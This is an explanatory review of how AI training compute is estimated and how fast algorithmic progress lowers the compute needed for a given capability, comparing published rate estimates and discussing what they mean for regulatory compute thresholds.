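# Algorithmic efficiency and the falling compute needed to train dangerous AI models

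## Training compute, algorithmic progress and thresholds: the basic ideas

Developers train modern AI models by having a computer process a very large body of data and adjust the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. The name is somewhat misleading, because better data contributes as well as better algorithms. With this progress, a result that once took a large data centre may later take a small one.

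Governments care about training compute because it is one of the few things about an AI project that an outsider may be able to check. The European Union and the United States have both written rules for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold, and some proposals for international agreements use thresholds too. How long a threshold stays useful depends on how fast the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

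### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme for multiplying and adding them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training run repeats the same steps over trillions of tokens: the network predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error and nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

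Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a computer's format for fractions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper on the use of compute in regulation, distinguishes FLOP, an amount of work, from FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. Its example is the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. In a week at that speed, the chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

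For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, splits the factor of six into two and four. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Working backwards from the error to the corrections takes about twice as much, which adds the other 4.

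Meta published enough about its Llama 3 model to test the formula. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the largest version has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reports. The formula does as well on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

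Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than five times GPT-3's.

For many recent models, N should count only the parameters that are active for a given token. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which part of the network consists of many parallel blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Its 33 trillion training tokens then imply about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overestimate the compute by a factor of 33.

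These are estimates, and the formula leaves out some computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, gives a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction even for entries in the most confident class.

### From chips and days to FLOP

When a developer publishes neither parameters nor tokens, an outsider can start from the hardware. The H100, Nvidia's widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, according to NVIDIA (2022). (The company's product page now lists almost double that, a figure that assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data; ordinary training gets the lower one.)

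No real run reaches the peak, because chips wait for memory and for each other. The fraction they do reach is the utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, and Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3. At 40%, one H100 running for 100 days does

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds × 100 days ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 29 for the same time. Llama 3's training works out to 1.1 million chip-days, or about 67 days without interruption on the 16,384 chips Meta used at the largest scale.

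For mixture-of-experts models, 40% utilisation may be too high an estimate. In a set of small experiments, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) recorded mean utilisation of 35.7% with a single expert and 22.0% with 32. A developer at 22% would need nearly twice as many chips as one at 40%. Large laboratories put much more engineering into their runs than small experiments do, so low utilisation probably most affects the small clusters that matter for covert or amateur training.

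### The line that shifts left

A graph can plot models' capability on the vertical axis against their training compute on the horizontal axis, using a logarithmic scale for compute so that each step to the right means ten times more. Models of different sizes trained with the same method lie roughly along a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, so reaching the same capability takes less compute. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter uses this picture to define two terms that recur throughout the literature.

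The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which an algorithmic improvement cuts the compute needed for the same result. With a gain of 6, a capability that used to take 10^25 FLOP takes 1.7 × 10^24. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain since some reference date. A developer who adopts the improvement and still uses 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what the same model would have taken without the improvement.

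Heim and Koessler point out that defining effective compute requires choosing a measure of performance to hold constant, and researchers have not agreed on which to use. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, changes smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Benchmark scores are closer to practical ability, but they can jump, and developers can game them. The measured gain from the same improvement can depend on which measure is used.

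The picture also assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. Suppose instead that the old line is a + b log C and the new one is a′ + b′ log C, with b′ larger than b. The gain then grows in proportion to C^(b′/b − 1). If the new line is 20% steeper, the gain rises by a factor of 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, and by a factor of ten between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP. With a scale-dependent improvement like this, tests on small models will understate the gain for a large laboratory, and the laboratory's figures will overstate the gain for someone with a few dozen chips.

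Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of training separately from algorithmic progress. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That fall reflects both better algorithms and chips that deliver more FLOP per dollar. Measuring training in FLOP instead of dollars excludes the effect of chip prices.

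Some authors express the rate of progress as a yearly factor and others as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by half. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

| Yearly factor g | Halving time | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 3.9 years |
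| 10× | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.7 years |

Published estimates span this whole range. Halving times make the rates look closer together than they are. Over three years, the compute needed falls 27-fold with a halving time of 7.6 months and a thousandfold with one of 3.6 months.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

There are two ways to read the shift in the graph. Reading across at a fixed height shows how much compute a known capability now takes. Catch-up progress is the speed at which this amount falls after some model has first reached the capability. Reading upwards at a fixed amount of compute shows the best capability that amount can achieve, and frontier progress is the rise in that capability due to better algorithms. Pilz and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between an access effect and a performance effect, but also include the price of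 chips.

If all the lines were straight and parallel and every developer had the same methods, the two would be equivalent. In practice, catch-up can be faster, because a follower knows the target is reachable, can read what others have published, and can learn from the finished model itself. So a high figure for catch-up, such as the 16× to 60× a year in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), does not imply that the leading laboratories' algorithms improve at that pace.

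Catch-up is what matters most for the spread of dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues argue that these capabilities will most likely appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, who keep their lead because they also benefit from every improvement. They expect the capabilities to then come within reach of more and more others. Society has the time between these two events to prepare.

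### Pretraining, post-training and running a model

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, which has traditionally taken most of the compute, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, which covers everything after that, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. The boundaries between stages are loose, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists "mid-training" and an extension to longer texts between pretraining and post-training.

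In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining when measuring a model's training compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, although post-training as a whole could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. That advice looks less safe now. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist for each of several domains before merging them into the final V4 model, and according to the newsletter post from Epoch AI, there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Small additions can also matter when a model is near a threshold. DeepSeek's pretraining, estimated above at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is 3% below the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act.

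Running a trained model also takes compute, called inference compute. Inference needs only the forward step, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For Llama 3 that is 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the compute used to train it would be enough to run it on about 47 trillion tokens.

Inference compute can partly replace training compute, because a model that reasons at length before answering often does better. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model took about a quarter of the larger one's pretraining compute by the same formula. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller model trails the larger one on tests of knowledge but gets comparable results on reasoning tasks when it is given a larger thinking budget. A threshold on training compute does not count this extra inference compute.

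### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It works because the teacher's output holds more information than ordinary text. A sentence from the web shows which word came next, while a teacher can supply the probability it gave to every possible next word, or a full worked solution to a problem that few people have written out.

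Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT language model with 3% of the compute used to train the original. The usual accounting covers only the student's training run and leaves out the teacher's, so distillation appears as a steep fall in required compute, but only developers with a stronger model to learn from can benefit. It mostly helps developers catch up and does much less to advance the frontier, though a laboratory can also distil its own specialist models into one, as DeepSeek did.

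### Why count compute at all

Regulators want to know how much harm a model could do, and training compute is only an indirect measure of that. Heim and Koessler write that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. They argue for using it anyway for practical reasons. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins from the planned size of the model and the data, whereas tests of dangerous capabilities need a model to test. If algorithms stay the same, reducing compute to stay below a threshold also makes the model less capable. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold doesn't affect small firms and academics. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute should serve as a first filter to decide which models need further scrutiny.

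Treaty designers have a further reason to focus on compute, which is that it is physical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases its proposals on tracking AI chips, since they come through a narrow supply chain and inspectors can count them. Big clusters also draw a lot of power. By Epoch AI's formula, an H100 with its share of servers and cooling takes about 1.4 kilowatts, so the 2,900 chips of the 10^25 FLOP run above would need 4 megawatts, and Llama 3's 16,384 would need 23. Algorithms have no comparable physical presence to track, and the paper names algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

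A compute threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, so as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing it. If algorithms improve by a factor of g a year, a training run just below the threshold has g times more effective compute each year than the year before. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep pace, but it then covers more developers, including smaller ones, which raises their costs and gives the regulator more work. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold might need to fall no faster than algorithms improve, and perhaps more slowly, because a society that has improved its defences can better tolerate a given capability.

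Even so, the regulator has to know roughly what g is. A capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today takes 2,900 H100s running for 100 days. After three years, training it in the same time would take 107 H100s if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, or three if it improves 10× a year.

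## Statistical estimates from past models

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from fitting a formula to records of past models. For each model, researchers collect the training compute, the release date and a test score. The formula has one term for compute and another for the date. The date term captures the improvement that compute does not explain, which researchers interpret as the effect of better algorithms and data.

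These estimates are possible only because models released at the same time differ in compute. If all developers had used the same amount of compute at any given time, no formula could separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. In practice, the largest models are mostly also the newest, which is one reason the estimates are so uncertain.

### Image recognition

The first widely cited figure came from retraining models rather than from a statistical fit. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, trained newer image classifiers and measured the compute each used to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. The target was AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the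 test images. EfficientNet, the best design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times fewer passes through the data, with half the arithmetic per pass. That is a halving time of about 16 months over seven years.

The 44× estimate is sensitive to small choices in how it is calculated. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping the count there would have reduced the gain to 30×. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They also thought 44× was probably too low, because the count starts with AlexNet and leaves out the advance that made AlexNet possible. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy by scaling up the methods of 2011 might have taken a hundred times more compute, or more.

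Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, replaced the single target with a formula covering all levels of accuracy. At its centre is a measure of effective compute:

log(effective compute) = constant + a × (years since 2012) + c × log(training compute)

Here a is the benefit of a year of progress and c the benefit of more compute, so a year of progress has the same benefit as multiplying compute by e^(a/c). Most later estimates use a similar ratio. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the formula to published ImageNet classifiers and estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared.

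They also tested how much the estimate depends on the target accuracy. According to their fitted model, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy (counting only the first guess) and every 0.7 months for 88%. The second figure is so extreme because early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach 88%. Choosing a hard target instead of an easy one can therefore make the estimated rate of progress ten times higher.

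### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The most cited estimate for language models is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered results for over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and could use 231 of them. The measure of performance is the loss on three standard collections of text, two of them taken from Wikipedia. Their starting point is a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

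L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each error shrinks as the model or the dataset grows.

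Ho and colleagues then modify the law so that parameters and data become more effective over time. They replace N with N × e^(g_N × t) and D with D × e^(g_D × t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. If g_D is 0.7, for example, a token is as useful as about two tokens from a year earlier. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g_N + g_D) each year.

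Each rate is one fitted coefficient divided by another, like the ratio a/c in the image study. The numerator is how fast that part of the loss falls per year, and the denominator is the exponent α or β. The published coefficients give 0.004/0.068 ≈ 0.06 for parameters and 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 for data. These sum to 0.96, so the compute needed falls about 2.6× a year. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamplings of the data and report a median halving time of 8.4 months, equivalent to a 2.7× fall per year.

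The fit cannot reliably support the conclusion that almost all of the measured progress comes from better use of data, even though its estimates suggest this. Neither yearly coefficient differs reliably from zero. When one is higher in a resampling, the other is lower, and only their combined effect is stable. The fit also cannot distinguish better data from algorithms that learn more from the same data.

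The overall estimate stayed fairly stable when Ho and colleagues changed the formula. They tried about 90 variants, scored each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit, and found a median estimate of 7.8 months across the ten best. Some variants let the exponents change over time, which would make progress depend on the scale of training. These predicted about as well as the preferred formula, so the data could not show whether progress depends on scale.

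The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The interval widened because the data were updated, but the central estimate stayed the same. Some 2026 publications still use the narrower range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) quotes 8.4 months with the original interval.

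Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in language models came from algorithms and how much from compute. To compare two models, they switched from the old one to the new one a factor at a time, in every possible order, and averaged each factor's contribution to the improvement. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, 81% of the improvement came from more parameters and data and 19% from using them more efficiently. Between a 2018 transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and GPT-3, 93% came from more parameters and data and 7% from efficiency. Across all the pairs they compared, they estimated that algorithms contributed 5–40% of the improvement.

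Algorithms can account for a small share of progress and still improve quickly. Ho and colleagues extrapolate that algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. For someone whose compute stayed fixed, the whole gain would come from algorithms. Ho and colleagues warn against taking the 22,000 figure literally, since they did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data.

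### Are all laboratories equally good?

In the formula, algorithmic quality depends only on the date, so a university group and a leading company that release models on the same day count as having equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

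If the developers with the best methods also train on the most data, the estimated effect of data will include some of the effect of their methods. The estimate of the exponent β will then be too high, and because β is in the denominator, the estimated rate of progress will be too low. The bias reverses if developers with superior methods save money by skipping large runs, since they can beat their rivals without them. Large datasets then go with worse methods, so the estimate of β is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high. Whitfill finds both cases plausible.

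Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and vary only the scale put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit puts it at 0.04. This gap is some evidence that selection biases the fit. If selection explains the whole gap, the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Dividing the exponent by nine would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to over six years, and the compute needed would fall by a factor of only about 1.1 a year.

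Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One, given in the 2024 paper, is that about 80% of its models with known compute fall between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range in which steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart. A six-year halving time is also hard to reconcile with the paper's rough check on released models, in which the compute needed to match a few well-known models halved every 6 to 15 months.

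Whitfill also ran a simulation using the real dataset sizes and dates, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of method was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories differ, but they show that a moderate correlation can halve or double the estimate.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives each developer its own term in the formula. It analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The progress shared by all developers came to 7.5× between the first and last parts of that period. Measured between the midpoints of those two parts, that is roughly 3.4× a year, close to the 2024 figure.

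The differences between developers were much larger than a year of shared progress. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. The study therefore answers only part of Whitfill's objection. A fixed term for each company removes lasting differences between companies, but a company may still decide how much compute to give each model after seeing how well its method works in small tests.

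### One scale for many benchmarks

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of what a model can do, and the best models reach the top of most benchmarks of practical ability within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around these problems by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Because the sets of models tested on each benchmark overlap, GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) can be compared even where they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

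To get from capability to algorithmic progress, the study assumes that

C = k log F + b

where C is now capability, F is training compute in FLOP and the logarithm is natural. The slope k says how much capability more compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The first step estimates k from models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. Only three families had enough public data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to capability. The second step uses this k to calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding those distilled from stronger ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore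 fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This central figure depends heavily on those 12 models:

| Family used to find k | k | Fall in compute needed per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so algorithms must have produced more of the improvement, which raises Δb. Each unit of capability is also equivalent to more compute, and both changes enter an exponent. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to drop it.

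Other ways of fitting the same data widen the range of estimates. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7× a year for the most capable models. This is probably too low, because larger models tend to use better algorithms and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20× a year, but compute rose over time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The choice of statistical method changes the estimate by a factor of about seven, and in each case the formula assumes that k is the same at every scale and date.

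### From time horizons to algorithms

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. This time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

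The study estimates from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families that the time horizon grows as effective compute to the power of 0.454. At that exponent, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the time horizon to double every seven months. Growth in physical training compute accounts for roughly 4× of this, which leaves about 3.5× for algorithms (95% interval about 2× to 37×). Later summaries often round the 3.5× to 3×.

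This estimate includes some gains from post-training, which the 2024 study of pretraining loss leaves out. But it again takes the effect of compute from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues caution that those may not represent the models in METR's data. They also inferred many of those families' time horizons from other benchmarks. The agreement with the 2024 figure is encouraging, but the intervals are so wide that it could easily be a coincidence.

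### What the old methods would have done

None of these studies has data on how well an old method would have performed with far more compute. For example, nobody has trained a 2012 network with 10^25 FLOP. Researchers instead extend the formula's curve beyond the available data, so the accuracy of the estimated gain depends on whether the curve has the right shape there.

Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that "the gain between 2020 and 2024" can mean two things. It can be the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 models, or the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching 2020 models. The two are equal if an improvement helps as much at every scale, but the first is larger if the improvement is scale-dependent. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that some important innovations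 are scale-dependent.

For someone with a small cluster who wants to reproduce a known capability, the saving is what matters. The fits combine both into a single rate, so it may be too high for small runs.

### A best guess of 10× a year

Converted to the same units, the central estimates are closer together than their intervals:

| Study | Performance held constant | Fall in compute needed per year | Interval |
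|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | loss on text | 2.7× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | about 3.4× | none given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | capability on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |

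Anson Ho, a lead author of both language-model studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The best guess is higher than any figure in the table, but Ho gives no calculation for it and says it might change from one day to the next.

Ho distrusts the published numbers for several reasons. Developers often keep training compute secret, so the datasets are small and many of their entries are estimates. Ho concedes that Whitfill's objection is potentially devastating for the 2024 paper. None of the studies fully captures post-training, where much of the recent improvement has occurred. The gains there may be large. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought gains equivalent to roughly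 10× more compute on some science and mathematics tests. That was a one-time improvement, so it does not give a yearly rate.

Benchmarks may bias the estimates the other way. If developers tune their models to the tests, scores rise faster than real ability, which makes progress look too fast. The 2025 study checked for this by comparing capability scores from benchmarks that leading developers report with scores from those they don't. Scores from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 higher on average, a difference that was not statistically significant and is small compared with the frontier's yearly rise of 0.55. Ho sees the risk as a reason to be slightly more sceptical of fast progress.

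Ho still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because different methods and statements from AI companies point to it. The case for 10× in particular is weaker, because it rests on a judgement about post-training that nobody has been able to check with public data, while the fits themselves centre on 3× to 6×. The uncertainty is also too large for a regulator to ignore. Over three years, the compute needed would fall 8-fold at the low end of Ho's interval and 125,000-fold at the high end.

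## How fast later models match earlier ones with less compute

Researchers can also measure catch-up progress directly from released models. They fix a capability level and track the least training compute used by any model that has reached it so far. The rate of catch-up is how fast this record falls. The method needs no fitted formula or other assumption about how capability grows with compute, and it counts everything that reduced the compute needed to train later models, including post-training and help from stronger models.

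This method also tends to overestimate efficiency gains. The lowest compute on record can only fall, so the measured gain is never below 1×. Most figures for training compute are estimates, and the record tends to go to a model whose estimate is too low. Such an error becomes more likely as more models come out.

### From 16× to 60× a year

Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in a December 2025 analysis for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI). The compute figures come from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections. The capability scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time the index was an average of ten benchmarks. Scher set a level at every five points, kept the models whose compute Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely", and drew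 the best-fitting line through the record-setters at each level:

| Score reached | Record-setting models | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted mean of the logarithms, using subjective weights. Levels with only two record-setters got zero weight, and the two lowest levels got less weight than the rest. This gives 57× a year, which Scher rounds to 60×, a halving time of two months.

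Most of the gap between the median of 16× and the weighted mean of 60× comes from one row. The line for a score of 45 falls about 330-fold in less than seven months, which is a yearly rate of 30,000×. Removing this row would lower the weighted mean to 25×, and also removing the row for a score of 25 would lower it to 17×. The median is therefore the better summary, but the larger figure has already been repeated elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range of estimates as 3× to 60× a year and cites Scher among its sources.

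The rows are also not fully independent, because a model that scores 45 counts at every lower level too. Five of the lines end with a record set on 10 September 2025, and the four lowest all start with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 21.5, but it appears as the first model to reach 5 because the weaker models before it have no usable compute estimate. A smaller model probably reached 5 earlier with less compute, in which case the lowest lines start too high and fall too fast.

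Scher tested how much the results depend on particular data. Using only the "confident" compute estimates gave a median of 13× and a weighted mean of 47×, while using every estimate, however speculative, gave a median of 70× and a weighted mean of 55×. Scher also removed the record-setting models one at a time and recalculated. At eight of the nine score levels with three or more record-setters, the rate stayed above roughly 7× a year whichever model was removed. At a score of 10, which has only three record-setters, the rate ranged from 1.2× to ten million× a year. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× because the database listed the wrong compute for a few models.

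After weighing this against the published literature, Scher's overall expectation for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

### Two Qwen models

Scher also checked the trend by hand on two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Six times the product of parameters and tokens is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher adds 10% for post-training, which makes 8.6 × 10^24. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with about 3.3 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. The same calculation gives 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7.8 × 10^23 with the 10% for post-training.

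The newer model came out 7.5 months later, used 11 times less compute and scored higher. An elevenfold fall in 7.5 months is equivalent to a 46-fold fall per year. The same elevenfold fall would have taken 7.1 months at a rate of 57× a year, about ten months at 16×, and more than two years at 3×.

Longer reasoning does not explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B needed less training compute than the older model. It does reason at length before it answers, and this makes it more expensive to run. It wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, against 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimates the cost at roughly $38 against $3.40. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, however, it needs only about 4 × 10^17 FLOP for the whole index, against 1.2 × 10^18 for the older model. (This rule leaves out the computation that grows with the length of the text, so it understates the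 total more for the model that writes more.) The two base models, before any post-training, are also very close in ability. This is only one pair, however, and Scher chose it partly because both models were unusually efficient for their dates.

### The same method on another scale

Ho and colleagues had already tried the direct method in an appendix to their 2025 study of 38 benchmarks, whose main estimate is 6× a year. They sorted models into overlapping bands of capability 0.3 units wide. Within each band, they started from the first model with a compute estimate, tracked the later models that set new records for low compute, and fitted a line if at least three models set records. Ten bands qualified, with rates from 2× to 400× a year and a median of about 10×.

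The study also estimated how much capability rose each year when training compute was held roughly constant. The median gain was about 0.4 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. Ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units, so a gain of 0.4 is equivalent to slightly more than a tenfold increase in compute. This agrees with the study's other estimate, although both draw on the same models.

Ho and colleagues called the method "quite unreliable" and gave an example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took around five times less compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Scher found it odd to distrust the direct method for its lack of data when the study's main estimate depends on only 12 models, fewer than the appendix uses.

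### Objections to the 60× figure

A critic who replied to Scher's post thought the main problem was that the results varied enormously with choices that should hardly matter, rather than the small number of models. With only the "confident" compute estimates, the rates at different levels ran from 1.2× to 19,400× a year, and with Grok 4 included, one level reached 2.65 × 10^16. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, similarly complains that although researchers can treat such cases as outliers and take the median, having to do so undermines trust in the approach.

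Scher agreed that nobody should rely on the exact number, but argued that even the lower results mostly lie well above 3× a year, the figure Scher had previously believed. Scher added that this belief was mistaken anyway, because the 3× estimate covers only pretraining.

The critic also suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were the main cause of the result. If a developer uses extra compute to make up for poor methods, the next equally capable model will look like a breakthrough. The critic suggested measuring two rates, one for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for catching up with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim.

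A related weakness, which Scher conceded, is that many leading models have no good compute estimate and so cannot set a record. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would have made that line less steep. A wasteful starting point can also be misleading. In Scher's data, Grok 3 opens the record at a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it a week later. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 3.5 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenfold difference that a week of progress does not explain.

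Scher accepted two important limitations, both of which favour later models: developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. The index also puts early models at a disadvantage by giving much weight to using software tools, a skill that hardly anyone trained models for in 2023.

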